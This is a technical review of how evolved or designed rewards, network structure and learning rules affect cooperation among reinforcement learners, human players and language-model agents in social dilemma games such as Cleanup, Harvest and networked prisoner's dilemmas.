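In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) used evolutionary selection to search for rewards for agents learning in groups, where short-sighted learners make a social dilemma worse. They used two video-game-like worlds, each with five players, episodes of 1,000 steps and a reward of 1 per apple.

In Cleanup, apples grow only while a separate body of water is clean enough. Waste keeps building up, and each episode starts with no apples growing until someone cleans. Cleaning earns no reward, and a player who cleans leaves the apples to others. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more remain nearby and stop growing where none are left, so if players quickly pick every apple, no more grow. In both games, a player can give up 1 unit of reward to reduce another player's reward by 50.

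The learners discount future rewards by 1% per step, so an apple 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of an apple now. This makes it hard for them to learn that overpicking does harm.

Wang and colleagues combined two loops. In the inner loop, a policy network chooses an agent's actions and learns from the agent's game reward plus an intrinsic reward. A small reward network calculates the intrinsic reward from a running total for each of the five players:

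e(t) = 0.975 e(t − 1) + r(t),

where r(t) is what that player has just earned in the game. Half of an apple's effect on the total fades within about 27 steps. Depending on its weights, the reward network can make an agent like or dislike other players' recent success.

In the outer loop, selection acts on a population of 50 agents. It copies the settings of fitter agents, including the learned policy, and makes small random changes to the reward network. Fitness is a moving average of apples collected minus fines. It excludes intrinsic reward, including any reward an agent gets when other players collect apples.

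### Random groups, sorted groups and shared rewards

The experiments varied which agents played together and which reward network each one used. Under random grouping, any five agents could play together. Under assortative grouping, a matchmaker ranked agents by their recent cooperation and grouped those of similar rank. The matchmaker measured cooperation in Cleanup by time spent cleaning and in Harvest by how far an agent's return fell below the group average.

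In another version, reward networks formed a separate population. The five players in each episode used the same reward network but had different policies. Selection was based on the group's total return for reward networks and on each player's own return for policies. The table gives group returns for reward networks that use past earnings.

| Grouping | Reward network | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
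| Random | None | 0 | 400 |
| Random | One per agent | No better than 0 | Moderately above 400 |
| Assortative | None | No better than 0 | No better than 400 |
| Assortative | One per agent | Very high | Very high |
| Random | Shared by all five | As high as with assortative grouping | As high as with assortative grouping |

In Harvest, a group gets a return of 400 if everyone picks as fast as possible. The two successful versions matched a reward that earlier researchers had designed by hand to penalize unequal earnings among agents.

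A hypothetical example shows why grouping matters. Suppose a reward network makes its holder clean, which produces 20 more apples for the five players to share equally, but the cleaner picks 10 fewer itself. In a random group, the cleaner gains 4 apples from its cleaning and loses 10, so its reward network tends to disappear. If all five players carry this network, each gets 10 more apples than in a group where nobody cleans.

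The matchmaker groups agents with the same objective, as local reproduction can on a graph. Sharing one reward network among all five players ensures that they all have the same objective. In Alger and Weibull's terms, this sets the assortativity of reward networks to 1, so selection favours the network that works best when everyone has it. Judging networks by the group's total return doesn't change which one selection favours, because the average player with a shared network earns exactly one fifth of that total.

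Assortative grouping protected the objective that made cooperation rewarding to learn, but grouping alone wasn't enough. Without a reward network to supply that objective, agents in assortative groups did no better than the baseline, probably because a learner among cooperators still collects more apples by leaving the cleaning to others. For the same reason, plain Q-learners on a lattice gain little from cooperative neighbours.

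The assortative result also depends on a matchmaker that agents can't deceive. The matchmaker's measure of cooperation in Harvest is crude, since an agent that is merely bad at finding apples also counts as cooperative. Sharing avoids this problem, but someone must install the same reward in every member of a group. Both methods assume that agents know exactly what the others earn.

The evolved networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find other players' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the two final weights were large and had opposite signs, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a more complex preference that may discourage overpicking. Reward networks that used the players' expected future earnings generally did worse and were less stable, probably because agents first had to learn to predict those earnings.

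### Prey that are drawn to predators

*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) describes a simulation without a matchmaker that produced rewards that are harder to explain. Up to 450 prey and 50 predators lived in a square field. Prey got energy from food, and predators got it from eating prey. Agents with more energy were more likely to reproduce and less likely to die, so a separate fitness score was unnecessary for selection.

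A prey agent learned from the reward

r = w_eat × food + 0.01 w_act × effort + 0.1 w_prey × P + 0.1 w_pred × D,

where P and D measure how close the nearest visible prey and predator are, from 0 when out of range to 1 at contact. Offspring inherited the four weights with random changes in either direction. Unlike in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, they inherited none of their parents' learned behaviour. Each run lasted 10.24 million steps, or nearly 500 generations of prey, and there were five runs under the standard settings.

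In three of these runs, most prey evolved a negative w_pred, which works like the penalty in the example above. Kanagawa and Doya call it fear and give the same reason for it, that individuals can't learn from their own death. In the other two runs, most prey evolved a positive w_pred, so they found it rewarding to be near predators.

These prey also evolved a strongly positive w_prey, which rewards staying close to other prey. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups may have replaced the need for each animal to avoid predators. In one run they examined, the prey had split into two lineages after about 5 million steps. The lineage with mostly positive w_pred formed larger groups, while the fearful lineage was more scattered and turned away from predators more sharply. Both survived for a long time, but the fearful lineage became the larger one between 8 and 9 million steps.

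This supports the idea that grouping and fear are alternative defences. It doesn't explain why w_pred became positive instead of drifting around zero, and no experiment removed the social reward to test whether the attraction to predators would disappear. The two-to-three split comes from only five runs, so it is weak evidence of how common the attraction would be. The attraction was more common when food was plentiful, but most populations with plentiful food contained a species that died out, and the comparison uses only 5 of 13 runs.

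Replacing the predators with fixed pitfalls gave a clearer case of a reward that draws agents towards harm. An agent that fell into a pitfall lost 10 units of energy, as much as ten pieces of food provide. Yet all five reported populations evolved a positive reward for seeing pitfalls. Food tended to accumulate around the pitfalls, and some agents survived three or four falls. The reward probably spread because it led agents to food, even though many died there.

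Predators with a large reach evolved a negative reward for eating in most runs. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that restraint kept the prey from running out, and in one run greedy predators died out after the prey population collapsed. But restraint benefits all nearby predators, including greedy ones, so the explanation is incomplete without a reason why restrained predators benefit more.

### Rewards based on genetic similarity

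Other researchers choose the reward themselves and study what learners do with it. In Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, each agent has a string of artificial genes, and its reward includes other agents' payoffs in proportion to the share of genes it has in common with them:

r*_i = Σ_j h_ij r_j.

Here h_ij is 1 for identical strings and 0 for strings that differ everywhere. In the donation game, cooperating with agent j adds h_ij b − c to agent i's reward, so cooperation is the better choice if h_ij exceeds c/b.

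The first experiment used 64 Q-learners on a complete graph, one for each possible string of six two-valued genes. Each learner could treat each opponent differently, and it learned to cooperate with those whose similarity to it exceeded c/b. With b = 2.5 and c = 1, an agent should cooperate with anyone who shares at least three of its six genes, or 41 of the other 63 agents. These relations don't form teams, because an agent with genes 000000 cooperates with both 111000 and 000111, which defect against each other.

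Rosseau and colleagues describe this as a match with Hamilton's rule. The formula is the same, but h isn't relatedness. Relatedness is zero for two random agents, and random agents here share half of their genes, so relatedness is 2h − 1. At b = 2.5, an agent that followed Hamilton's rule would help only the six agents that differ from it in one gene. The experiment confirms that Q-learners can find the action their reward favours, but it provides no evidence that selection would produce this reward.

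In the other experiment, 64 agents lived in eight communities of eight. Agents in the same community had the same three genes. Each agent had nine neighbours on average and now had to treat them all alike. Cooperation increased as b/c rose and as the number of links between communities fell. It was also more common than among agents that learned only from their own payoffs.

The graph affects cooperation here through the mix of neighbours each agent has. An agent gains reward by cooperating if its neighbours' average similarity exceeds c/b. If a link inside a community is ten times as likely as a link between two communities, average similarity is about 0.75, so b/c must exceed 1.3. If all links are equally likely, the threshold is about 2. Cooperation on a large regular graph of the same degree would need a ratio of 9 under death–birth copying. The learners need a much lower ratio because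 their reward already includes their neighbours' payoffs.

### Rewards that depend on reputation

A reward can also make agents care about their neighbours only when those neighbours have behaved well. In *Emergence of cooperation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 Q-learners on a square lattice, each with four neighbours, and averaged the results over at least 20 runs per setting. Each pair of neighbours plays what amounts to a donation game, in which a cooperator loses c and its partner gains 1 + c, and each agent's payoff is the average over its four games.

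An agent's reputation lies between 0 and 1 and rises or falls by a fixed step each time it cooperates or defects. If R is the average reputation of its neighbours, the agent's reward is

(1 − R) × own payoff + R × average payoff of its neighbours.

Cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by c and raises the average payoff of its neighbours by (1 + c)/4. It therefore increases the reward if −(1 − R)c + R(1 + c)/4 is positive, which gives

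R > 4c / (1 + 5c).

If two neighbours have perfect reputations and two have none, R = 0.5, which is enough when c is below one third. If three have perfect reputations and one has none, R = 0.75, which is enough for every value of c studied, up to 1. Clusters affect these learners in a way they don't affect plain Q-learners, because being surrounded by cooperators makes cooperation itself more rewarding.

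In the simulations, the lattice could reach full cooperation when c was 0.42 or less. At 0.45 and 0.47, some runs ended in high cooperation and others in defection, depending on the random start. Cooperation first fell sharply, then recovered if a large enough cluster of cooperators had survived. At higher values of c, defection took over. Cooperation also disappeared when agents learned fast or gave little weight to future rewards.

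Reputation changes what the agents maximise but not the payoffs of the game. Because the payoffs don't change, Zhao and colleagues conclude that reputation promotes cooperation without directly rewarding it. But in a neighbourhood with perfect reputations, an agent ignores its own payoff, so its objective is mis-specified.

Some designs reward cooperation more directly. In *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule*, Du, Li and colleagues (2026) use a weighted average of an agent's game payoff and its reputation as the reward. Reputation rises by one point out of 100 for each cooperative act. Cooperation on their lattice increased with the weight on reputation, except when agents learned extremely slowly or valued distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones. When reputation has all the weight, the prisoner's dilemma no longer affects the reward, so agents that cooperate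 do so because the designer rewards cooperation itself.

The results in *MAPPO-LCR* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) let readers calculate the effect of such a payment. Its 40,000 agents on a lattice each belonged to five overlapping groups of five and played a public goods game in which contributions grow by a factor z. An agent that contributes gives up 5 and gets back z in total, so contributing raises its payoff only if z exceeds 5. Without a bonus, the population switched from defection to cooperation at this threshold. With a bonus of 0.75 for each cooperator in the agent's own group, it switched at z = 4.4, consistently across 50 runs.

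The bonus counts the agent itself, so every cooperator receives 0.75 whatever its neighbours do. This direct reward alone lowers the threshold to 4.25, which is enough to explain the whole shift without an effect of the lattice.

### Caring about parts of a network

In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) returned to Cleanup and Harvest with a graph that determines only whose rewards an agent values. All agents share one field, and anyone can take anyone's apples. They studied networks of 5, 7, 9 and 20 agents, with five random seeds for each full experiment. Agents that valued nobody else's rewards earned an average of 48 in Harvest and 3 in Cleanup.

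In one version, each agent adds all its neighbours' rewards to its own. In a star network of five agents, if cleaning lets every agent pick one more apple, the improvement is worth 5 to the hub, which counts everyone's reward, but only 2 to a leaf, which counts its own and the hub's. The hub became a full-time cleaner in all five seeds and collected no apples. In Harvest, the published index of how rewards are distributed implies that the hub ended up with about 3% of the group's total reward.

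Under another preference, agents value only neighbours on a shortest path to the best-connected position in the network, so the leaves of the star care about the hub. The hub picked apples while the leaves cleaned, and the hub's share of the total reward rose to about 38% in Harvest and 66% in Cleanup. The graph and the game were the same as before, so the change came from who cared about whom.

Agents that valued only neighbours in the same triangle divided the work in Cleanup. At least one member of each triangle cleaned full time while others picked apples, and agents outside the triangles picked apples without cleaning. Gao and Ventresca also observed that well-connected agents in Harvest fined others at their own expense, and interpret this as protecting the apples of neighbours those agents valued. The hub of the star learned to fine others in only two of five seeds.

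### What happens when selfish mutants can enter

A reward that increases cooperation after a designer gives it to everyone may still lose to a selfish one. The studies differ in whether they allow this to happen:

| Study | Can rewards mutate? | Whom a selfish mutant meets |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, random groups, own rewards | Yes | Agents with any reward |
| Wang and colleagues, assortative groups, own rewards | Yes | Agents that have recently behaved alike |
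| Wang and colleagues, shared rewards | Yes | Only players with the same reward |
| Kanagawa and Doya | Yes | Any agents nearby |
| Rosseau, Zhao, Du, Yang, Gao and their colleagues | No | Not applicable |

A selfish mutant can exploit agents with other rewards only in the experiments with individual rewards and in the predator–prey simulation. When Wang and colleagues allowed this in random groups, rewards based on other players' earnings did not improve results in Cleanup. A selfish reward network can also arise in the version where all five players share one, but then there are no players with other rewards to exploit. Selfishness can still enter through the policies in this version, because selection copies them according to each player's own return.

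Some of the designed rewards look vulnerable to mutants that value only their own payoff. In the lattice of Zhao and colleagues with c = 0.4, each agent earns 1 when everyone cooperates. Such a mutant defects and earns 1.4. Its reputation falls to zero, which lowers R for each neighbour to 0.75, still above the 0.53 required for cooperation. The neighbours therefore keep cooperating with the mutant and earn 0.65 each.

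Whether the mutant's objective would then spread depends on the update rule. With these payoffs, the ratio of benefit to cost is 1.4/0.4, or 3.5. Under death–birth updating and weak selection, cooperation on a large lattice of degree 4 needs a ratio above 4, which here means c below one third. When c is between one third and 0.42, the designed reward can therefore sustain full cooperation among learners, even though selection would favour defectors over unconditional cooperators. The agents of Grund and colleagues did withstand less friendly mutants, but under a reproduction rule that let successful clusters grow when distant agents died.

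## Tests with people and language models on fixed networks

In the models, cooperation on a graph depends heavily on whether agents copy successful neighbours or learn from their own rewards. Experiments on fixed networks can test which rule people follow, and researchers have recently run similar games with language models.

### An experiment with 1,229 students

In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues placed 1,229 Spanish students aged 17 and 18 on two virtual networks. On a square lattice, 625 students had four neighbours each. The other 604 played on a network with hubs and had between 2 and 16 neighbours. In every round, each student chose either to cooperate with all neighbours or to defect against all of them. Two cooperators earned 7 each, a defector facing a cooperator earned 10, and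 anyone facing a defector earned 0. The students kept the same neighbours for 51 rounds, then played 59 more in which their neighbours changed every round.

On both networks, cooperation started at around 60%, dropped quickly to about 40% and then drifted down to about 30%. The two curves were almost identical. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026), which later repeated the experiment with language models, reports that the students' average over all rounds with fixed neighbours was 37% on the lattice and 41% on the network with hubs. With changing neighbours, the averages were 29% and 32%. Every student played the rounds with changing neighbours second, after 51 rounds of experience, so the difference doesn't establish that fixed neighbours raised cooperation.

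The experiment is also a weaker test of the theory of hubs than its title suggests. The theory depends on the high total payoffs of hubs, which the students never saw. The software rescaled every payoff to the viewer's own number of neighbours, to stop students from guessing how many neighbours others had. If a neighbour had earned 10 from two games, for example, a student with five neighbours saw 25. Even a student who always copied the highest earner on the screen was therefore comparing average payoffs, and averaging largely removes the advantage of hubs in the models too.

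### Conditional cooperation

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that a student's own last action and the share of neighbours who had just cooperated predicted the student's next action. The payoff differences the student could see didn't predict it, and students didn't copy their best-paid neighbours. This pattern is called moody conditional cooperation, and *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010) had already reported it on a smaller lattice. The table gives the probability of cooperating from the straight lines that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues fitted to their data.

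| Student's last action | Network | If no neighbour cooperated | If all neighbours cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Lattice | 46% | 58% |
| Cooperated | Hubs | 48% | 60% |
| Defected | Lattice | 35% | 20% |
| Defected | Hubs | 31% | 28% |

These lines help explain why the network made so little difference. Let x be the share of students who cooperate, and suppose that everyone's neighbours cooperate at this average rate. On the lattice, cooperation then stays constant when

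x = x(0.457 + 0.122x) + (1 − x)(0.350 − 0.149x),

which gives x = 37%. The lines for the other network give 39%. Both values are bound to be close to the observed averages, since the lines come from the same data. But the equation contains neither the neighbours' payoffs nor their number, so the network can matter only through clustering, and the response to neighbours is too weak for clustering to matter much. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) had predicted this result. In its simulations, a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators reached the same level of cooperation on very different networks as in a well-mixed population.

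Differences between people explain part of the "moody" pattern, although the word suggests that a person's own defection makes that person less cooperative. Students who often cooperate make up a large share of those who have just cooperated. If each student on the lattice had cooperated at a fixed personal rate, with the variation between students that Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues report, the average probability of cooperating would have been about 44% after cooperation and 33% after defection. The fitted lines give 50% and 30% at the average level of cooperation, so fixed differences could account for about half of the 20-point gap.

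Other rules may fit the data as well. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) fitted the same experiment with a model in which players balance their own payoff against conformity to a norm. But no fixed mixture of types can explain the slow decline in cooperation after the first few rounds. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute it to conditional cooperators gradually becoming defectors.

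### When a fixed network did help

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (*Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, 2014) suspected that earlier experiments had failed because their payoffs didn't satisfy the rule b/c > k. They had people on rings play the donation game, with each person choosing one action towards all neighbours. In the laboratory, with two neighbours and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 6, cooperation stayed high for 50 rounds when neighbours were fixed and declined when neighbours changed every round.

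Rand and colleagues then ran an online experiment that combined benefit-to-cost ratios (b/c) of 2, 4 and 6 with 2, 4 and 6 neighbours (k). Cooperation was stable in the second half of the game when b/c exceeded k, and kept falling otherwise. Combinations with b/c equal to k did no better than those with b/c below k. Clusters of cooperators formed only when b/c exceeded k, and in those cases defectors did not earn significantly more than cooperators. The difference in cooperation remained after the researchers controlled for b/c itself.

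| | Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | Rand and colleagues, laboratory | Rand and colleagues, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,229 | 109 | 1,163 |
| Neighbours | 4, or 2 to 16 | 2 | 2, 4 or 6 |
| Benefit-to-cost ratio | Equivalent to 5.67 | 6 | 2, 4 or 6 |
| Rounds with fixed neighbours | 51 | 50 | 15 |
| Groups with fixed neighbours | 2 | 7 | 36 |
| Cooperation with fixed neighbours | Fell to about 30% | Stable | Stable only if b/c > k |

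The first ratio comes from a general form of the rule. If T is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector, cooperation needs

(T + R − P − S) / (T + P − R − S) > k.

The left side equals b/c in the donation game and 17/3, or 5.67, in the 2012 experiment. Most earlier experiments did not meet this condition. For example, Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, found no significant effect of the network in groups of 24, but the effective ratio was 2.67 and each player had five neighbours. The 2012 lattice met the condition because each player had four neighbours, so the rule alone can't explain why the results differ. The number of rounds can't explain the difference either, because it was almost the same in the laboratory experiment.

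Rand and colleagues point out that the 2012 study had only one group per network, and that school students may experiment more than older players. The fitted lines support the second point. On the 2012 lattice, cooperators whose neighbours had all cooperated switched to defection in the next round about 42% of the time, compared with 5% in the online games where b/c exceeded k. Such switches break up clusters. Rand and colleagues calculate that even a 5% rate raises the required ratio from 4 to 4.99 for players with four neighbours, so a much higher rate could easily push it above 5.67. But frequent switching may also result from failing cooperation. In the online games where b/c didn't exceed k, the rate was 14%.

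The payoffs also differed in how much a player could gain by defecting, which probably mattered. In 2012, a student with four cooperating neighbours earned 28 by cooperating and 40 by defecting, or 43% more. In the laboratory game of Rand and colleagues, a player with two cooperating neighbours earned 100 points by cooperating and 120 by defecting, or 20% more.

Reciprocity can also produce the threshold b/c > k, so the rule's success doesn't prove that people copy successful neighbours. Suppose that each neighbour cooperates with a probability equal to the share of their own k neighbours who cooperated in the last round. A player who cooperates once more loses kc but raises each neighbour's probability of cooperating by 1/k. Across k neighbours, the player can expect one extra cooperative act, worth b, in the next round, and so gains overall if b exceeds kc.

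Rand and colleagues doubt that repeated play alone explains their result, because cooperation declined with fixed neighbours whenever b/c was too low. But this calculation also predicts a decline in those cases. It also fits the 2012 results, in which students who had just cooperated were slightly more likely to cooperate if their neighbours had, and students who had just defected were slightly less likely to. On average, then, a cooperator could expect almost no extra cooperation in return.

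### Learning with an aspiration level

Conditional cooperation may not require people to look at their neighbours' actions at all. Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, simulated players who know only their own action and payoff. Each player has an aspiration level A, a payoff above which it is satisfied. If r is its average payoff per neighbour, the strength of its reaction is

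s = tanh[β(r − A)],

where β sets its sensitivity. If q is the probability of the action it has just taken, the new probability is q + (1 − q)s when s is positive and q + qs when s is negative. The player thus repeats actions that satisfied it more often and others less often.

Ezaki and colleagues placed these players on a 10 × 10 lattice. The payoff was 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting on a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Players took the opposite of their intended action 20% of the time. The table shows how one round changes the behaviour of a player that was equally likely to cooperate or defect, with A = 0.5 and β = 0.4.

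| Cooperating neighbours | Chance of cooperating next, after cooperating | Chance of cooperating next, after defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 44% | 44% |
| 2 of 4 | 61% | 27% |
| 4 of 4 | 73% | 22% |

A cooperator is satisfied only if some of its neighbours cooperate. A defector earns at least 1, which is above its aspiration level, so it becomes more likely to defect again whatever its neighbours do. In full simulations, many players who have just defected already have a probability of cooperating so low that it can't fall much further, so the decline in the last column weakens or disappears. This resembles the human pattern. Cooperation also drops over about the first 20 rounds and then levels off.

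The human pattern appeared when A was between 0 and 1 and β wasn't too small. When A was between 1 and 3, mutual defection left players dissatisfied, so they returned to cooperation and the pattern disappeared. Random graphs with equal degrees and groups of five without a lattice gave much the same results, so the pattern comes from the learning rule.

The range from 0 to 1 lies between the payoff of an exploited cooperator and that of a defector among defectors. In the 2012 experiment both earned 0, so there was no such range, and the simulations therefore explain the general pattern better than they explain that experiment. In *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017) reported further support from people playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games.

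Aspiration learning may also reconcile the two sets of human results. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* simulated aspiration learners with two neighbours each. With b/c = 6, they cooperated more when their neighbours were fixed than when their neighbours changed every round. With b/c = 2, fixing the neighbours did not increase cooperation. The benefit b matters to these learners, unlike to Q-learners in the donation game, because an aspiration learner doesn't compare its payoff with what defecting would have earned. If its neighbours cooperate and b is large, its payoff from cooperating meets its aspiration, so it keeps cooperating.

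### Language models in the 2012 experiment

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues gave nine language models with publicly available weights the same networks, payoffs and colour-coded choices as the students. Each agent received its neighbours' choices and their rescaled payoffs from the previous round only. The models differed widely in how much they cooperated. The researchers chose Meta's Llama 4 (llama4:16x17b) for further runs because its average level of cooperation on the lattice was closest to the students'.

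With fixed neighbours, its cooperation also fell early and then stabilised at similar levels on both networks. The next table compares average cooperation and its standard deviation across individuals.

| Network | Students' average | Model's average | Variation between students | Variation between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 37% | 29% | 17 points | 7 points |
| Hubs, fixed neighbours | 41% | 31% | 16 points | 15 points |
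| Lattice, changing neighbours | 29% | 24% | 21 points | 5 points |
| Hubs, changing neighbours | 32% | 36% | 21 points | 9 points |

The match on the lattice is weak evidence because this model was chosen for that match. On the network with hubs, the agents cooperated more when their neighbours changed, whereas the students cooperated less. Agents on the lattice hardly differed in how often they cooperated. If identical agents had each cooperated at random 29% of the time for 51 rounds, their cooperation rates would have had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points by chance.

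The agents' responses to their neighbours differed even more from the students'. On the fixed lattice, the probability of cooperating differed between agents and students by 39 percentage points on average after a player had cooperated, and by 22 points after a player had defected. Replacing a fifth of the agents with ones that chose at random reduced the 39-point difference to 25, so noise explains only part of the mismatch. People and agents can therefore have similar averages while following different rules, and they might no longer behave alike if the payoffs or the network changed.

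### Personality and position

In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) varied the agents' personalities instead of comparing the agents with people. Each of the 50 copies of LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small model, received a prompt describing one of 16 personality types. Each copy could choose a different action towards each neighbour and had a memory of earlier rounds with that neighbour, so unlike the students in 2012, it could punish a defector without harming anyone else.

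In games between two agents, "feeling" types cooperated 76% of the time and "thinking" types 22%. On networks, cooperation was highest on a regular graph with four neighbours per agent and tended to fall as Qiu rewired more links at random. On a network where hubs made up less than 10% of the agents, changing the hubs' personalities raised overall cooperation from 28% to 67%.

An experiment with people gave a similar result. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* reports that offers became fairer when people with strong preferences for fairness occupied the hubs. In both cases the experimenters decided who became a hub, so neither result shows that a network with hubs would make cooperative or fair types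 more common. In Qiu's two-agent games, thinking types earned slightly more than feeling types, so selection by payoff in a well-mixed population of all 16 types would initially favour the thinking types, which are less cooperative.

### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

An agent may cooperate without responding to payoffs. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this in a game without a network, using one model from each of five developers: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Six players started with 40 units each and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group's total contribution was below 120 units, everyone lost their remaining units with probability p.

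At p = 0.1, a group that contributes nothing keeps an average of 36 units per player, while one that shares the target equally keeps 20. Yet four of the five models contributed about 20 units per player at every positive risk. All of the models except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed at p = 0, when contributing couldn't benefit anyone. Several models correctly identified the more profitable strategy when asked separately, but hardly changed their contributions.

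When the prompt stated that only the agent's own payoff mattered, most models contributed much less at zero risk. With this prompt, only GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed clearly more at high risk than at low risk, averaging 20 units at p = 0.9 and 8 at p = 0.1. The original prompt never stated a goal, so some of the apparent cooperation may reflect goals the models assumed. Strong risk aversion could explain constant contributions at positive risk, but not contributions at zero risk.

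### Selection among language models

In the network games of Ferraz de Arruda and Qiu, each agent keeps the same model and personality prompt, if it has one, throughout. These games can test how given agents respond to their neighbours and whether the graph changes the outcome, but not which behaviour the graph would select. When agents see only one earlier round, as in the repeat of the 2012 experiment, the games also can't reproduce any slow change in a person's strategy that depends on long experience.

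Huynh and colleagues measured what each model earned in mixed groups, then calculated which model would spread if agents copied others with higher payoffs. In a population of six agents, who all play together, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least relative to its partners. After this selection, groups would reach the target 47% of the time at p = 0.9, compared with 76% if the models were equally common. In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its share.

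The reason is the same local competition that cancels the advantage of altruism in Taylor's model. When six agents are the whole population, each unit an agent contributes helps all its competitors as much as itself, so agents that contribute less do better than the others. In a larger population, an agent also competes with members of other groups, which may have missed the target. The favoured model changed once the population reached seven or eight agents, although it also depended on strong selection and on which models took part.

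Huynh and colleagues cite two other studies that applied selection to language models' strategies or prompts. In one, copying based on payoff led larger groups to selfish outcomes. In the other, prompts evolved towards defection when selection acted on individuals but remained cooperative when it acted on groups. A direct test of b/c > k would place language-model agents on a fixed graph, vary the benefit while keeping the number of neighbours constant, and let each agent adopt the prompt of a successful neighbour. Ferraz de Arruda, Qiu, Huynh and their colleagues didn't include that step.
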